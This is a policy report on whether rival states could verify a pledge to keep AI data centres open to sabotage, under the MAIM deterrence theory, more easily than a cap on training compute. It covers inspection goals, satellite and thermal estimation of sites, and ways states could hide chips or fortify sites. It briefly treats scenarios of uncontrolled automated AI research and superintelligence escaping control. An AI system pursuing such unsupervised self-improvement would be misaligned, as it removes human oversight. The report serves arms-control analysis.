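# Is it harder to verify that AI sites are vulnerable than to verify limits on AI training?

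## What would it mean for states to agree to keep their AI sites vulnerable?

Under an agreement to keep AI sites vulnerable, which this report calls agreed vulnerability, rival states (in practice the United States and China) would each leave their large AI computing sites open to attack or sabotage by the other. The purpose is to prevent either side from using a protected site to build an AI system powerful enough to dominate everyone else. The idea grew out of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a theory of deterrence that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang set out in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). The main alternative is a training cap, a more familiar sort of arms control in which states agree to limit the computation used to train any one AI model. The value of either agreement depends largely on how well each side can check that the other is keeping it, and it isn't obvious which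 agreement is easier to check.

### What an AI computing site does

The AI models at issue are very long lists of numbers called weights, which are set by training. A program shows the model a piece of text, compares the model's prediction of what comes next with what does come next, adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this over trillions of words. Inference is the use of the finished model. The weights stay fixed, and the computer uses them to answer a user's question. The same hardware can do both training and inference.

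That hardware consists of AI chips, processors that perform huge numbers of multiplications and additions at once. The Nvidia H100 is the usual reference chip, so analysts often measure computing capacity in H100-equivalents. A data centre is the building or group of buildings that houses the chips and their network cables, power supply and cooling.

A rough calculation shows why big training runs need big sites. A common rule of thumb is that training a model takes six FLOP (arithmetic operations by a computer) per weight for each word fragment in the training text. A model with a trillion weights, trained on 17 trillion fragments, therefore takes about 10^26 FLOP. An H100 chip can perform around 10^15 FLOP per second at its peak and perhaps 40% of that in practice, so one chip would need roughly 8,000 years. To finish in 100 days, a developer needs about 29,000 chips. Each draws about 1.4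 kilowatts, counting the rest of the server and the cooling, for a total of around 40 megawatts, or about as much as 30,000 American homes. Larger runs need proportionally more chips and power. The chips also have to exchange updates constantly, so developers like to keep them close together.

The trained model, by contrast, is small. A trillion weights fit on a single large storage drive, and anyone with access can copy them elsewhere. Bombing a data centre after training may therefore destroy the hardware but not the model, so an attacker who wants to stop a model from existing has to act before training finishes.

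### The threat behind MAIM

Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, and Schmidt used to run Google. Wang then headed the data company Scale AI and is now Meta's chief AI officer. Their argument starts from what they call a bid for dominance, in which one state races to build superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks, in the hope of gaining a monopoly on power. A superintelligence might find rival states' hidden nuclear submarines, or design a missile defence good enough to stop those states from striking back.

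The route that worries them most is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research with no people involved. They imagine one AI that does first-rate research at 100 times human pace, copied 10,000 times. Even if these copies sped up progress only tenfold, a decade of development would take a year. The rivals of a state that tries this lose whether or not it keeps control of the result. If it does, it can dictate terms to them, and if it doesn't, everyone is in danger, including that state.

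Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that rivals would not sit still. They would disable the project, and a state that expects this has much less reason to begin. In the shorter account in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #49*, the threat of intervention could be enough by itself. The means of attack form a ladder, from the least violent to the most:

| Rung | Examples that Hendrycks and colleagues give |
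|---|---|
| Espionage | Spying on developers' workplace messages, personal devices and facilities |
| Covert sabotage | Stealing model weights; quietly degrading training runs; making chips fail more often |
| Overt sabotage | Cyberattacks on data centres or their power plants; deleting code |
| Physical attack | Strikes on data centres or their power plants |
| Broader hostilities | A large attack on many data centres; threats to assets unrelated to AI |

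They want rival governments to discuss this ladder openly, so that nobody mistakes a cyberattack on a training run for the start of a general war. They also think the upper rungs will probably be unnecessary.

The name mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) recalls mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which each side could destroy the other even after absorbing a first strike. But as Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) explain in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, nuclear deterrence rests on retaliation, whereas MAIM rests on pre-emption, meaning that the rival acts before an AI project is complete. Critics doubt that rivals could observe AI progress well enough to time this. Because MAIM depends on pre-emption, each state has to leave its most valuable computers within its rival's reach, while a nuclear power protects its missiles so that it can answer an attack.

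Hendrycks and colleagues think states can already attack each other's AI sites. They argue that nothing can currently defend an above-ground data centre against hypersonic missiles, and that burying one would take three to five times as long as an ordinary build and push total spending into the several hundreds of billions of dollars. Cooling the world's largest supercomputer underground is a hard engineering problem, and adding ten times as many chips later would be prohibitively difficult. Insiders and hackers could still attack a buried site, and a rival could sabotage it during the years of construction. Hendrycks and Khoja add that security at most AI laboratories was "remarkably lax" and that powerful states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years.

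The size and heat of a large data centre clearly make it hard to hide under a mountain. The estimates of how long a buried one would take to build and how much it would cost are less certain, because no engineering study supports them. Even if they are right, a government that believed its survival was at stake might still build one.

### What the proposal asks for, and what it leaves open

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a pledge not to harden AI sites would be useful even if hardening them is impractical. They say rumours that a rival is fortifying its sites could set off a panic even if the rumours were false, and that "formal understandings" not to fortify would provide reassurance and help to keep the standoff steady. Their model is the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union accepted tight limits on missile defence so that both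 stayed open to a retaliatory strike. Each watched the other mainly with its own satellites and sensors. A pledge on AI sites would do little to dispel rumours if nobody could check that states were keeping it.

The pledge takes up one sentence of their chapter on deterrence, which does not define fortification. It is therefore unclear whether the pledge rules out a reinforced roof, an air-defence battery that happens to stand near a data centre, or better computer security. A ban on better computer security would be hard to reconcile with another part of the strategy, which calls on developers to guard model weights far more closely against terrorists and other rogue actors, since security that keeps out a criminal gang will also slow down a rival's intelligence service. The chapter also includes no minimum size for the sites covered, no duty to declare them, no rule against spreading chips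 over many places, and no agreed penalty for a breach. Hendrycks and Khoja later described the commitment more narrowly, as avoiding hardening "in ways that could be seen as a drastic escalation", which leaves room for milder kinds.

They also recommend building large data centres in remote areas. Their stated reason is to keep cities out of the crossfire if a data centre is attacked, much as nuclear powers put missile silos far from large populations. The recommendation can sound like part of the same pledge, but its purpose is not to make the sites easier to attack.

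Transparency is the other large element. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a state that can threaten sabotage has the leverage to demand inspections, and that both sides gain if those inspections distinguish a destabilising project from a data centre that only answers consumers' questions. They cite the Open Skies Treaty, under which states allowed unarmed observation flights over their territory. More speculatively, they suggest that an AI system could examine code and commands inside a facility and report only whether the facility is creating new destabilising models, so that no human inspector sees any secrets.

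These inspections would examine what the chips are doing, which is called workload verification. This differs from checking whether a building has a thick roof, and a pledge against fortification would not by itself require it. Hendrycks and colleagues want both the inspections and the pledge, but they don't work out how an inspector would confirm that states were keeping the pledge.

Hendrycks and Khoja think the standoff already exists and that states need only recognise it. They say that minimal forms of MAIM need no new treaty, while more stable forms include verification and enforcement. An agreement to keep AI sites vulnerable would be one of the more stable forms, and it would have to be more definite than anything they have written.

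### Three conditions for staying vulnerable

An agreement would have to secure three things to make the threat of sabotage dependable. Hendrycks and colleagues do not list them this way, but each follows from how the threat is meant to work.

A site is exposed if it is known and its owner has not buried, armoured or specially defended it. States that reach an understanding against fortification agree to keep their AI sites exposed.

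Concentration means that a state's AI chips sit in few enough places that an attack on them would stop a major project. If a state kept 300,000 chips in three open buildings, they would be an easy target. Spreading them across 300 open buildings, linked well enough to train one model together, would still leave each building exposed, but an attacker would have to bomb targets across the whole country. Hendrycks and colleagues observe that most AI computing now sits in large data centres, but allow that AI development may need less centralisation in the far future.

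A declaration is complete if it leaves out no significant site or stock of chips. On the figures above, a hidden stock of 29,000 H100s could train a 10^26 FLOP model in 100 days, even if inspectors found that every declared site was vulnerable. What counts as "significant" depends on the size of model the parties fear and on how long a state could cheat without being stopped. With a tenth of the chips, the same training run would take about three years.

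A state could satisfy all three and still train the largest model in history, because the agreement doesn't limit what the chips compute. Training is constrained only by the possibility that a rival will attack.

### The alternative: a cap on training

A training cap, by contrast, would allow a state to put its computers in a bunker, as long as no training run there used more than the agreed number of FLOP.

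Governments fear particular AI capabilities, such as designing weapons or automating AI research, and in principle they could agree to limit what AI systems can do (a capability limit). But a developer can test a model's abilities only once some version of the model exists, the tests can miss things, and two governments could argue for years over what a result means. Computation, by contrast, is a quantity that a developer can estimate before a training run begins, and it depends on physical chips that have to be manufactured, shipped and installed.

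Training computation also tracks capability fairly well. Hendrycks and colleagues report a correlation of over 95% between the computation used to train a model and its performance on standard tests. They add that "scaling laws", the regular improvement of models with more computation, have held across fifteen orders of magnitude, and they compare computation with fissile material, whose quantity influences the yield of a bomb. But the models in their chart run from roughly 10^22 to 10^25 FLOP, and a strong correlation over a thousandfold range is of little help in judging which of two similar-sized models is more dangerous. Better training methods also get more capability out of the same computation each year, so a cap fixed in FLOP would grow looser unless the parties kept lowering it.

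Hendrycks and colleagues still reject a halt to AI development. They argue that militaries want the capabilities a moratorium would forbid, and that without verification each side would suspect the other of secret work and continue its own. A training cap is milder than a halt, but states would have the same reason to suspect each other of cheating.

### Where governments stand in late 2026

Neither an agreement to keep AI sites vulnerable nor one to limit AI training is on the public agenda between Washington and Beijing. In September 2026 the two governments agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with a further exchange due by November. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, which differ mainly in that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence".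 In October 玉渊谭天's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a post by a commentary account tied to China's state broadcaster, listed the likely topics for November: how to grade AI risks, which incidents to report and how fast, and how to bring more countries into the discussion.

Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for coordination against AI safety risks and for keeping AI under human control, but it does not mention limits on training or hardening sites. The next day, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two leaders had also agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human being involved, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control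 of military SI* notes that no written statement after the talks included that understanding.

The US–China AI dialogue was to resume on 27 November, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a Taiwanese news report. On 24 November, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), a commentary on what the two sides should discuss next, still described it as due that month.

The existing restrictions on computing are one-sided. In the week of the Shenzhen meeting, AsiaOne reported, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese entities rent in overseas data centres. The Straits Times article *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quoted Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, who called an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

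## Why might checking vulnerability be no easier than checking a cap on training?

To verify agreed vulnerability, inspectors would have to rule out hidden sites, which would mean accounting for nearly all of a country's AI chips. Inspectors who could do that might be able to check a training cap as well, even though checking a cap would also require knowing what the computers at each site were doing.

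### The objection

Set out in steps, the objection is:

1. Agreed vulnerability protects a state only if it can confirm that its rival has no significant hidden computing site.
2. Confirming this is also the hardest part of verifying a training cap.
3. Inspectors who can confirm it know where the rival's chips are, and governments can give them the means to check what those chips compute.
4. So a state that can verify agreed vulnerability can verify a training cap with little extra work.
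5. A training cap limits the dangerous activity itself, while agreed vulnerability only keeps that activity within reach of an attack.

Conclusion: states able to verify agreed vulnerability would do better to agree on a cap, and a promise to stay vulnerable would add little.

No published author seems to make the whole argument, though several make parts of it. An article in War on the Rocks, an American defence publication, describes data centres as visible infrastructure and suggests that, once states have identified them, an agreement could require logs of their use, which is close to the third step. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, comes nearest to the spirit of the objection in *Refining MAIM* (2025). It argues that states should draw their red lines earlier, at advanced chip manufacturing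 or the gathering of chips into data centres, because rivals can monitor these more easily than AI research.

An unsigned reader's comment under an essay from Forethought, a research organisation, loosely resembles the conclusion itself. The essay, *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, discusses a proposal by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, for a US–China deal that would pause progress in AI software and let each side destroy the other's computers if the other cheated. The essay raises several doubts about the threat of destruction. The comment replies that good enough verification of computing would resolve most of them, but gives no argument for this.

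The first step of the objection is hard to deny, since one large hidden site would defeat the purpose of leaving the others vulnerable. The claim that hidden sites are the hardest part of verifying a cap is more doubtful. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, see the central difficulty as showing that a state has applied agreed rules to its computations. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, also warn of "a large leap" from locating a data centre to determining how its owner uses it. If they are right, inspectors could finish verifying agreed vulnerability and still have most of the work of verifying a cap left to do.

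### What inspectors would have to confirm

Baker and colleagues, most of whom work at the American research institute RAND, break verification into smaller goals. They adapted their scheme from nuclear safeguards. Under those safeguards, as *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) describes, a state declares the amount and location of all its nuclear material, and inspectors check that it isn't using the declared facilities for weapons. AI companies would similarly declare which large clusters of chips they own and what they use them for. Inspectors would then have four goals, shown here with a cap of 10^26 FLOP:

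- **1.A: declared uses are accurate.** A developer that reports a training run of 5 × 10^25 FLOP, when the true figure was 2 × 10^26, has made a false declaration.
- **1.B: declared uses obey the rules.** A developer might report 2 × 10^26 FLOP honestly and hope that nobody objects.
- **2.A: declared clusters have no undeclared uses.** A developer might train a secret model on chips that it reported as idle.
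- **2.B: there are no undeclared clusters.** A developer might keep unreported chips inside a known data centre (2.B.1) or somewhere else entirely (2.B.2).

The table lists the claims that inspectors would have to confirm under each agreement and matches each claim to the closest of these goals. Baker and colleagues did not design their scheme for agreed vulnerability, so some of the matches are loose.

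| Agreement | Claim | What inspectors must confirm | Closest goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed vulnerability | Exposure | The owner has not buried, armoured or specially defended any declared site | None |
| Agreed vulnerability | Concentration | The chips sit in few enough places that an attack would stop a major project | 2.B, in part |
| Agreed vulnerability | Completeness | The declaration omits no significant site or stock of chips | 2.B |
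| Training cap | Chip counts | Each declared site holds the number of chips its owner reported | 2.B.1 |
| Training cap | Workload | The chips did what their owner reported, and no run went over the cap | 1.A, 1.B, 2.A |
| Training cap | Adding up of linked runs | Runs reported as separate are not stages in training one model | 1.A, 1.B |
| Training cap | Completeness | The declaration omits no significant site or stock of chips | 2.B |

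Linked runs need a separate check because training can stop and resume. A developer could train a model up to the cap, save its weights, and continue from them in what it calls a new run, perhaps at another site. Each run would be legal by itself, but training the finished model would have taken more computation than the cap allows.

The table lists completeness under both agreed vulnerability and the cap, as the objection implies. It lists chip counts only under the cap, but they belong under both, because an inspector can't judge whether a state has concentrated its chips without knowing roughly how many are at each site. The main extra task in checking agreed vulnerability is then exposure, while a cap also requires checking workload and linked runs.

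A state that can count and locate its rival's chips could also agree to limit the chips themselves. This strengthens the objection, because such a limit would restrict the danger without anyone inspecting workloads. However, a limit on hardware is cruder than a cap on training. It would restrict harmless uses along with dangerous ones, and a patient developer could still train a large model by running fewer chips for longer.

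### How much the two jobs overlap

How much harder a cap is to verify depends on how much work the two agreements share and how much each adds. If, for illustration, the shared work of counting chips and ruling out hidden sites takes 10 units of effort, checking exposure takes 1, and checking workloads and linked runs takes 2, then verifying vulnerability takes 11 units and verifying a cap takes 12. The two are about equally hard, so the objection is right. If the shared work takes only 2 units and the workload checks take 10, the totals are 3 and 12, and the cap is four times as hard to verify.

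A cap on training would take more effort to check than agreed vulnerability, but the checks could be just as reliable. Baker and colleagues point out that a cheat will choose the method inspectors are least likely to catch, so a verification system is about as reliable as its weakest part. Suppose inspectors have a 50% chance of finding a hidden site, a 95% chance of noticing a fortified one and an 80% chance of spotting a false report about workloads. A careful cheat would build a hidden site under either agreement, so inspectors would catch the cheat only about half the time. If the chance of finding hidden sites rose to 90%, inspectors would catch a careful cheat 90% of the time under agreed vulnerability and 80% of the time under a cap. The difficulty of checking workloads therefore matters most once states have become good at finding hidden sites.

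Baker and colleagues acknowledge an exception to this rule. A state could keep some chips at an undeclared site and misuse others at a declared one, with each violation too small to stand out. They suggest setting a stricter threshold for each check, perhaps half the overall limit. Under agreed vulnerability, a state has less room to combine violations this way, because it may use its declared chips however it likes.

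The two agreements may also require inspectors to find hidden sites of different sizes. With the H100 figures used earlier, a training run of 10^24 FLOP needs only about 290 chips for 100 days, drawing around 0.4 megawatts. A run of 10^28 FLOP over the same period needs about 2.9 million chips and 4 gigawatts. Inspectors checking a low cap have to look for very small hidden sites, while inspectors checking agreed vulnerability can ignore much larger ones if states fear only the largest projects.

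Agreed vulnerability does not limit the models a state may train openly. A state could train a very powerful model at a declared site, copy the weights to a hidden one, and run thousands of copies there to do AI research. The hidden site would need only enough chips to run the model, which might be far fewer than it took to train it. If a cap on training held, the state would have no such model to copy. Verifying agreed vulnerability could therefore require searching for smaller hidden sites than verifying a cap would. Whether it does depends on how many chips an automated research project would need, and there is no settled estimate of that.

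### Three meanings of "harder"

People who say that one agreement is harder to verify than the other may mean that the technology doesn't exist yet, that the checks reveal too many secrets, or that governments would have to take too much on trust. Which agreement is harder to verify can depend on which of these they mean.

A cap on training is, at present, technically harder to check than vulnerability. Harack and colleagues judge that states could not verify rules on data-centre computations today but could do so after five years of serious effort. In their account, a state's own satellites and spies can show roughly how much a rival is investing in computing and power, but cannot reliably show what the computers do. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* reports no known prototype that meets its proposed thresholds for confirming that chips are only doing inference. A site's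 exposure to attack is simpler to check, since satellites can see at least some of it.

Harack and colleagues base their judgement on deliberately pessimistic assumptions. One is that developers will be able to train large models across many scattered data centres with little loss of efficiency. Inspectors would then have to cover small sites as well as large ones. Scattered training would also undermine agreed vulnerability, because developers would no longer need to concentrate their training in a few places.

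Checking the cap also looks more intrusive, at least if governments mainly fear theft. According to Baker and colleagues, declarations of what chips are used for would contain model weights and algorithms, an AI company's most valuable secrets. They propose checking this information with devices that report little more than whether the company has complied. A declaration of which clusters a company owns is less sensitive. They note that an adversary could use it to choose military targets, but they think deterrence and shielding could reduce the risk. An agreement to keep sites vulnerable would rule out shielding, and it is partly meant to help the adversary choose targets. A government that fears bombing more than theft might therefore prefer to show inspectors its workloads.

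Much also depends on whether "open to attack" includes cyberattack. Plan A's data centres would have to be very secure against cyberattack to pass inspection, according to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, so its sites would be open to physical attack but protected from hackers. If a pledge also required sites to stay open to hackers, each state would have to let its rival study its computer security, which could be more intrusive than any check on training.

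Trust is a separate problem from secrecy. A state can rely on its own satellites, but it may doubt a monitoring device that its rival helped to build or could have tampered with. Governments also have to decide how much uncertainty to accept. War on the Rocks cites the 1963 nuclear test-ban talks, in which the numbers each side proposed reflected political judgements about acceptable uncertainty more than technical ones. A wrong judgement would probably do more harm under a cap, because a state that kept to the cap while its rival cheated would have held back its own AI development for nothing. Under agreed vulnerability, it could have kept training.

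### MAIM's own case against a moratorium

Hendrycks and colleagues make a version of the choice that the objection criticises. They call a moratorium treaty toothless because it lacks verification, and the same complaint applies to a training cap.

Yet MAIM's proponents also want inspections that could identify a destabilising project, and AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* lists communication and verification between rivals among the main elements of their framework. Inspectors who could identify such a project would be doing much of the workload verification that a cap on training requires. If such inspections are feasible, the lack of verification is a weak reason to dismiss a moratorium. If they aren't, MAIM loses the inspections that are supposed to make it more stable.

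The likely answer is that a moratorium also lacks enforcement, which the threat of sabotage would supply. Hendrycks and Khoja write that wary rivals would be unlikely to accept a voluntary halt without a way to "detect and deny violations". They say states will not rush to set up verification without a strong reason, and that deterrence provides one. On this view, states begin with espionage and the threat of sabotage, use that pressure to obtain inspections, and only then agree on finer limits. Agreed vulnerability would preserve the threat until then, so it could be worthwhile even if the eventual goal were a cap.

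This is a good answer to who would stop a cheat, but a weaker one to how anyone would notice the cheating, which was the original complaint about a moratorium. MIRI calls the reasoning circular, because a state needs inspections to know when to carry out its threat but is supposed to obtain the inspections by making the threat. In MIRI's view, the state could avoid this by threatening things not clearly connected with dangerous AI, but MIRI considers that unprecedented, and states would have reason to resist it as blackmail. Hendrycks and Khoja think ordinary spying is enough to begin with. They expect the step from automated AI research to superintelligence to take months or years, which would give a rival time to act. MIRI replies that it might happen too fast for that, and that even a correct warning at that stage leaves little room for error.

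The threat of force can also back a limit on AI. MIRI's essay opens with a 2023 article in *TIME* by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who called for an international moratorium and said that its members should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. MAIM's supporters therefore can't claim that only their approach has a means of enforcement. But a government that plans to enforce a cap with airstrikes also needs its rival's data centres to stay within reach of its missiles.

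## How much of a site's exposure can be seen from outside?

Supporters of agreed vulnerability reply that an inspector can see whether a data centre is under a mountain without going inside, whereas nobody can see a training run. This argument is strong for burial and heavy armour, which require construction that satellites can track. It is weaker for the other things that determine whether an attack would succeed, such as computer security, mobile air defences, spare chips and the attacker's own weapons.

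A state can also photograph its rival's sites without asking permission. Arms control negotiators call satellites and other remote sensors "national technical means."

### Estimating a site's size from its cooling equipment

The most detailed public method comes from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the growth of AI. Its analysts use commercial satellite images, permits and company statements, so a government with its own spy satellites should be able to do at least as well.

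Analysts identify AI data centres in satellite images by looking for cooling equipment alongside rows of backup generators and an electrical substation, a combination that distinguishes them from warehouses and factories. AI data centres need a lot of cooling because they pack their chips tightly, and nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* gives the example of a rack of 72 Nvidia chips that draws over 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as a rack in an ordinary data centre. The equipment that removes this heat has to stand outdoors, where satellites can see it.

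Epoch AI's *Methodology* then goes from heat to chips in roughly these steps:

1. Identify the type of cooling equipment, count the units, and count or measure their fans. This works best with images in which each pixel covers 30 centimetres or less.
2. Estimate how much heat each unit can remove. Epoch AI fitted a statistical model to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, relating capacity to features such as the number and diameter of the fans.
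3. Multiply by the number of units, then divide by an allowance for heat from power supplies and lighting. The result is the site's IT power, meaning the electricity available to the computers themselves.
4. Infer which chips the building holds from who owns it and when it opened. Epoch AI assumes that chips go into use about three months after their sale.
5. Divide the IT power by the power that each chip needs, including its share of the server and network.
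6. Multiply the number of chips by the speed of each, and convert the total into H100-equivalents.

To illustrate the fifth step, suppose each chip draws 700 watts and including its share of the other equipment multiplies that by 1.74, to about 1.2 kilowatts. A building with 79 megawatts of IT power could then run around 65,000 chips.

Analysts can check the images against permits. American data centres normally need an air-quality permit for their diesel generators, and the application often lists the number and size of the generators to be installed. Epoch AI had six estimates of the total power of each building at OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, ranging from 139 to 190 megawatts, and settled on 147. Permits are harder to find in many other countries, so an American analyst looking at Chinese sites would have to rely more on images.

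### The estimate for Google's Omaha site

Epoch AI's *Google Omaha*, updated in September 2026, estimated that Google's site in Omaha, Nebraska, had 237 megawatts of IT power and computing capacity equal to about 199,000 H100s. The site then had three working buildings, each with an estimated 79 megawatts.

A draft air permit from the State of Nebraska (2025) covers fourteen cooling towers at the first two buildings. Together the towers can circulate 144,480 gallons of water a minute. At the standard rate of 4,396 watts of cooling for every three gallons a minute, that is about 212 megawatts, or 106 per building. Epoch AI's figure of 79 megawatts of IT power per building is about a quarter lower, which leaves room for heat from other equipment and perhaps for some spare cooling.

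Epoch AI cites this permit as near-perfect confirmation of its cooling model, which produced 210.5 megawatts. But Epoch says that figure is for the seven towers of one building, while the permit gives the matching capacity for fourteen towers at two buildings. The mistake is probably in Epoch's explanation, because the 79-megawatt estimate makes sense only if 210.5 megawatts covers both buildings. If the model did produce that figure for seven towers, it was wrong by a factor of two.

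The step from power to chips is less certain. The table breaks Epoch AI's running totals for Omaha into the amount that each building adds:

| Building | Start of operation | IT power | H100-equivalents added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | April 2024 | 79 MW | 40,000 |
| 2 | November 2024 | 79 MW | 48,000 |
| 3 | June 2026 (estimate) | 79 MW | 111,000 |
| 4 | January 2028 (projection) | 79 MW | 304,000 |
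| 5 | July 2028 (projection) | 79 MW | 401,000 |

The buildings would look much alike from above, but the fifth would have ten times the computing capacity of the first. The difference comes entirely from assumptions about which generation of chips Google installs, and those assumptions can change. One version of the Omaha entry in Epoch AI's *Satellite explorer* lists 108,000 H100-equivalents for the first two buildings, while the September entry lists 88,000 at the same power. Google's eastern site in Council Bluffs, Iowa, also has an estimated 237 megawatts, but Epoch AI puts its capacity at 339,000 H100-equivalents.

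Epoch AI expects its estimates of IT power to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time. For Omaha, that means between 170 and 330 megawatts. Product specifications allow for errors of up to a factor of two in either direction. When Epoch AI compared its model with other evidence, the results fell between 77% and 118% of the reference values. But it had adjusted the model using some of the same data, so the model may do worse on new sites. Mistaking one kind of cooling equipment for another can cause a much larger error. Epoch AI once calculated 1.5 gigawatts for a Microsoft data centre in Wisconsin, which is unrealistic for a building of its size, because it had mistaken air-cooled condensers for cooling towers.

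These errors matter less for judging a site's exposure than for verifying a limit on chips. Omaha is a major site at 170 or 330 megawatts, and an attacker would want to be able to reach it either way. An inspector who had to confirm that Google owned no more than 199,000 H100-equivalents would need much better evidence.

### What satellite images and heat can add

In the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, a trained image analyst compared company announcements with satellite images. The analyst had also worked on Epoch AI's database, so the study is not a fully independent test of the database's method.

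The first case was a 100-megawatt data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. Its builder, Khazna, announced in October 2024 that construction had begun, and an image from the previous day showed disturbed ground at the site. On 21 April 2025 the company announced that the steel structures were complete. An image taken 18 days earlier showed that workers had not finished laying the foundations, and the steelwork was only nearing completion in August. The images were good enough to catch a false claim about construction progress, and an inspector watching for fortification would have a similar task.

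The second case was xAI's Colossus site in Memphis, Tennessee. Its power capacity, estimated from the cooling equipment, was 200 to 500 megawatts, which included the published figure of 300. Aerial photographs from April 2025 showed 35 gas turbines, although the available permits covered only 15. After public complaints, the company began removing the extra turbines, and a satellite image from October showed 12.

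The Federation concluded that ordinary satellite images work better for following construction than for watching a finished site. They can't show chips, and once construction ends, little may visibly change except the cars in the car park. Clouds can also block the view. The Federation's analyst still recommended satellite images as one way to check future international agreements, noting that the International Atomic Energy Agency already has a team that uses them for nuclear inspections.

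Thermal images could show more about a working site. The company SatVu launched a thermal imaging satellite in March 2026 that can distinguish areas of heat about 3.5 metres across. SatVu's *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* (2026) claims that such images reveal which cooling units and substations are running, and so when a data centre starts work. Its example is an image of a Bitcoin mine in Texas. According to *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center*, that image probably dates from 2023, before SatVu's previous satellite failed. The claim is plausible because working computers must give off heat, but the evidence comes mainly from a company that sells the images.

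Heat also shows only that computers are using power. *Vulcan Weekly Research*, from the monitoring company SynMax, describes warm cooling equipment at Abilene, photographed from a drone, as "definitive evidence of live AI workloads". But thermal images can't be used to distinguish AI training from AI inference, or either of them from Bitcoin mining. A state would also need its rival's consent to fly a drone over a data centre, or would have to violate the rival's airspace.

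Under agreed vulnerability, ambiguity about workloads does not matter, because the agreement allows any computation. Thermal images would be most useful for spotting a building that looks empty but is running, or warm vents on a hillside where no data centre is supposed to be.

### Whether burial or armour would show

A state that wanted to bury a large data centre would have to excavate a large cavern. As a rough guide, the Ajman project has a footprint of 100,000 square metres for 100 megawatts of computing. A cavern with the same floor area and a height of ten metres would require removing a million cubic metres of rock, or about 100,000 truckloads of ten cubic metres each. Denser racks would allow a smaller cavern, but the trucks, access roads and piles of rock would still be hard to hide.

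A buried version of Omaha would still need 237 megawatts of electricity for its computers and a way to get the same amount of heat to the surface. Observers could look for power lines, substations, cooling towers and large vents with no obvious purpose. Some cooling methods are less conspicuous. Epoch AI mentions pouring hot water into a river, although American law regulates this, and the standard Amazon data centre houses tens of thousands of AI chips without any obvious fans outside. Epoch AI expects that design to become less workable as chips draw more power in less space.

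The cooling equipment that reveals a buried site also leaves it partly open to attack. *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026), from the American think tank Brookings, points out that disabling cooling systems, transformers or generators can shut down a large computing cluster. A missile that can't reach the chips could still destroy the cooling towers above them. But the owner could restart the chips after replacing the towers, so the attack would cause a long outage, whereas an unburied site might have lost its chips permanently.

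Armour above ground is harder to see than excavation, but it should also be visible while it is being built. For an ordinary data hall, builders usually clear the land, lay foundations, raise a steel frame and add a roof. Thick concrete walls or a heavily reinforced roof would look different. Once the outer cladding is on, a strong roof and a weak one may look the same from above. A state would therefore need frequent images while the walls and roof are going up, or an inspector who could measure the roof afterwards.

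According to MAIM's estimate, burying a site multiplies its construction time by three to five. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) reports that the sites it tracked took, or would take, between 1 and 3.6 years to go from the start of construction to one gigawatt of total power. Multiplying the two ranges gives 3 to 18 years for a buried site of that size. Epoch AI's figures come from sites above ground, so they don't confirm the multiplier, which might be too high for a state that could reuse a mine or an existing military tunnel.

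But the multiplier has little effect on whether a rival can see a site being built. Even if a gigawatt site takes only one year to build, a rival has time to take a dozen monthly images. The multiplier matters more for what the rival can do with the warning, because three years would leave much more time for diplomacy or sabotage than one.

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a state that fortifies its AI project while refusing transparency and negotiation would give its rivals "ample confirmation" of its belligerent intentions. An image of a reinforced roof no longer supports that conclusion, because drones have hit commercial data centres and given owners an ordinary reason to build one. An agreement would have to specify how much protection against terrorists, storms and small drones it allowed, or each side could mistake the other's routine precautions for preparation to seek dominance.

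### What images leave open

Defences against hackers can't be seen from outside. A company can disconnect its training computers from the internet, change who has access to them or fix weaknesses in their software without altering the building. If an agreement requires sites to remain vulnerable to cyberattack, satellites can't verify that part of the agreement.

Satellites can often see an air or missile defence launcher in the open, but a mobile one can arrive after the satellite has passed or the inspector has left. An inspector could confirm that no battery stood within ten kilometres of a site on a given day, but would find it much harder to confirm that none could get there within three days. Large fixed radars are easier to monitor. A state would also have air defences for its cities and military bases, and some of these would cover nearby data centres without being moved.

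Spare chips would let a state recover from an attack, and chips in storage use no power and give off no heat. A rack of 72 chips takes up about half a square metre of floor, so the 29,000 chips that could train a 10^26 FLOP model in 100 days would fit in about 400 racks. Stored side by side, those racks would cover less than a tennis court. The owner would still need a hall with power and cooling to run the chips. A rival could look for large, finished halls that seemed idle, but their owners might be waiting for customers or a grid connection.

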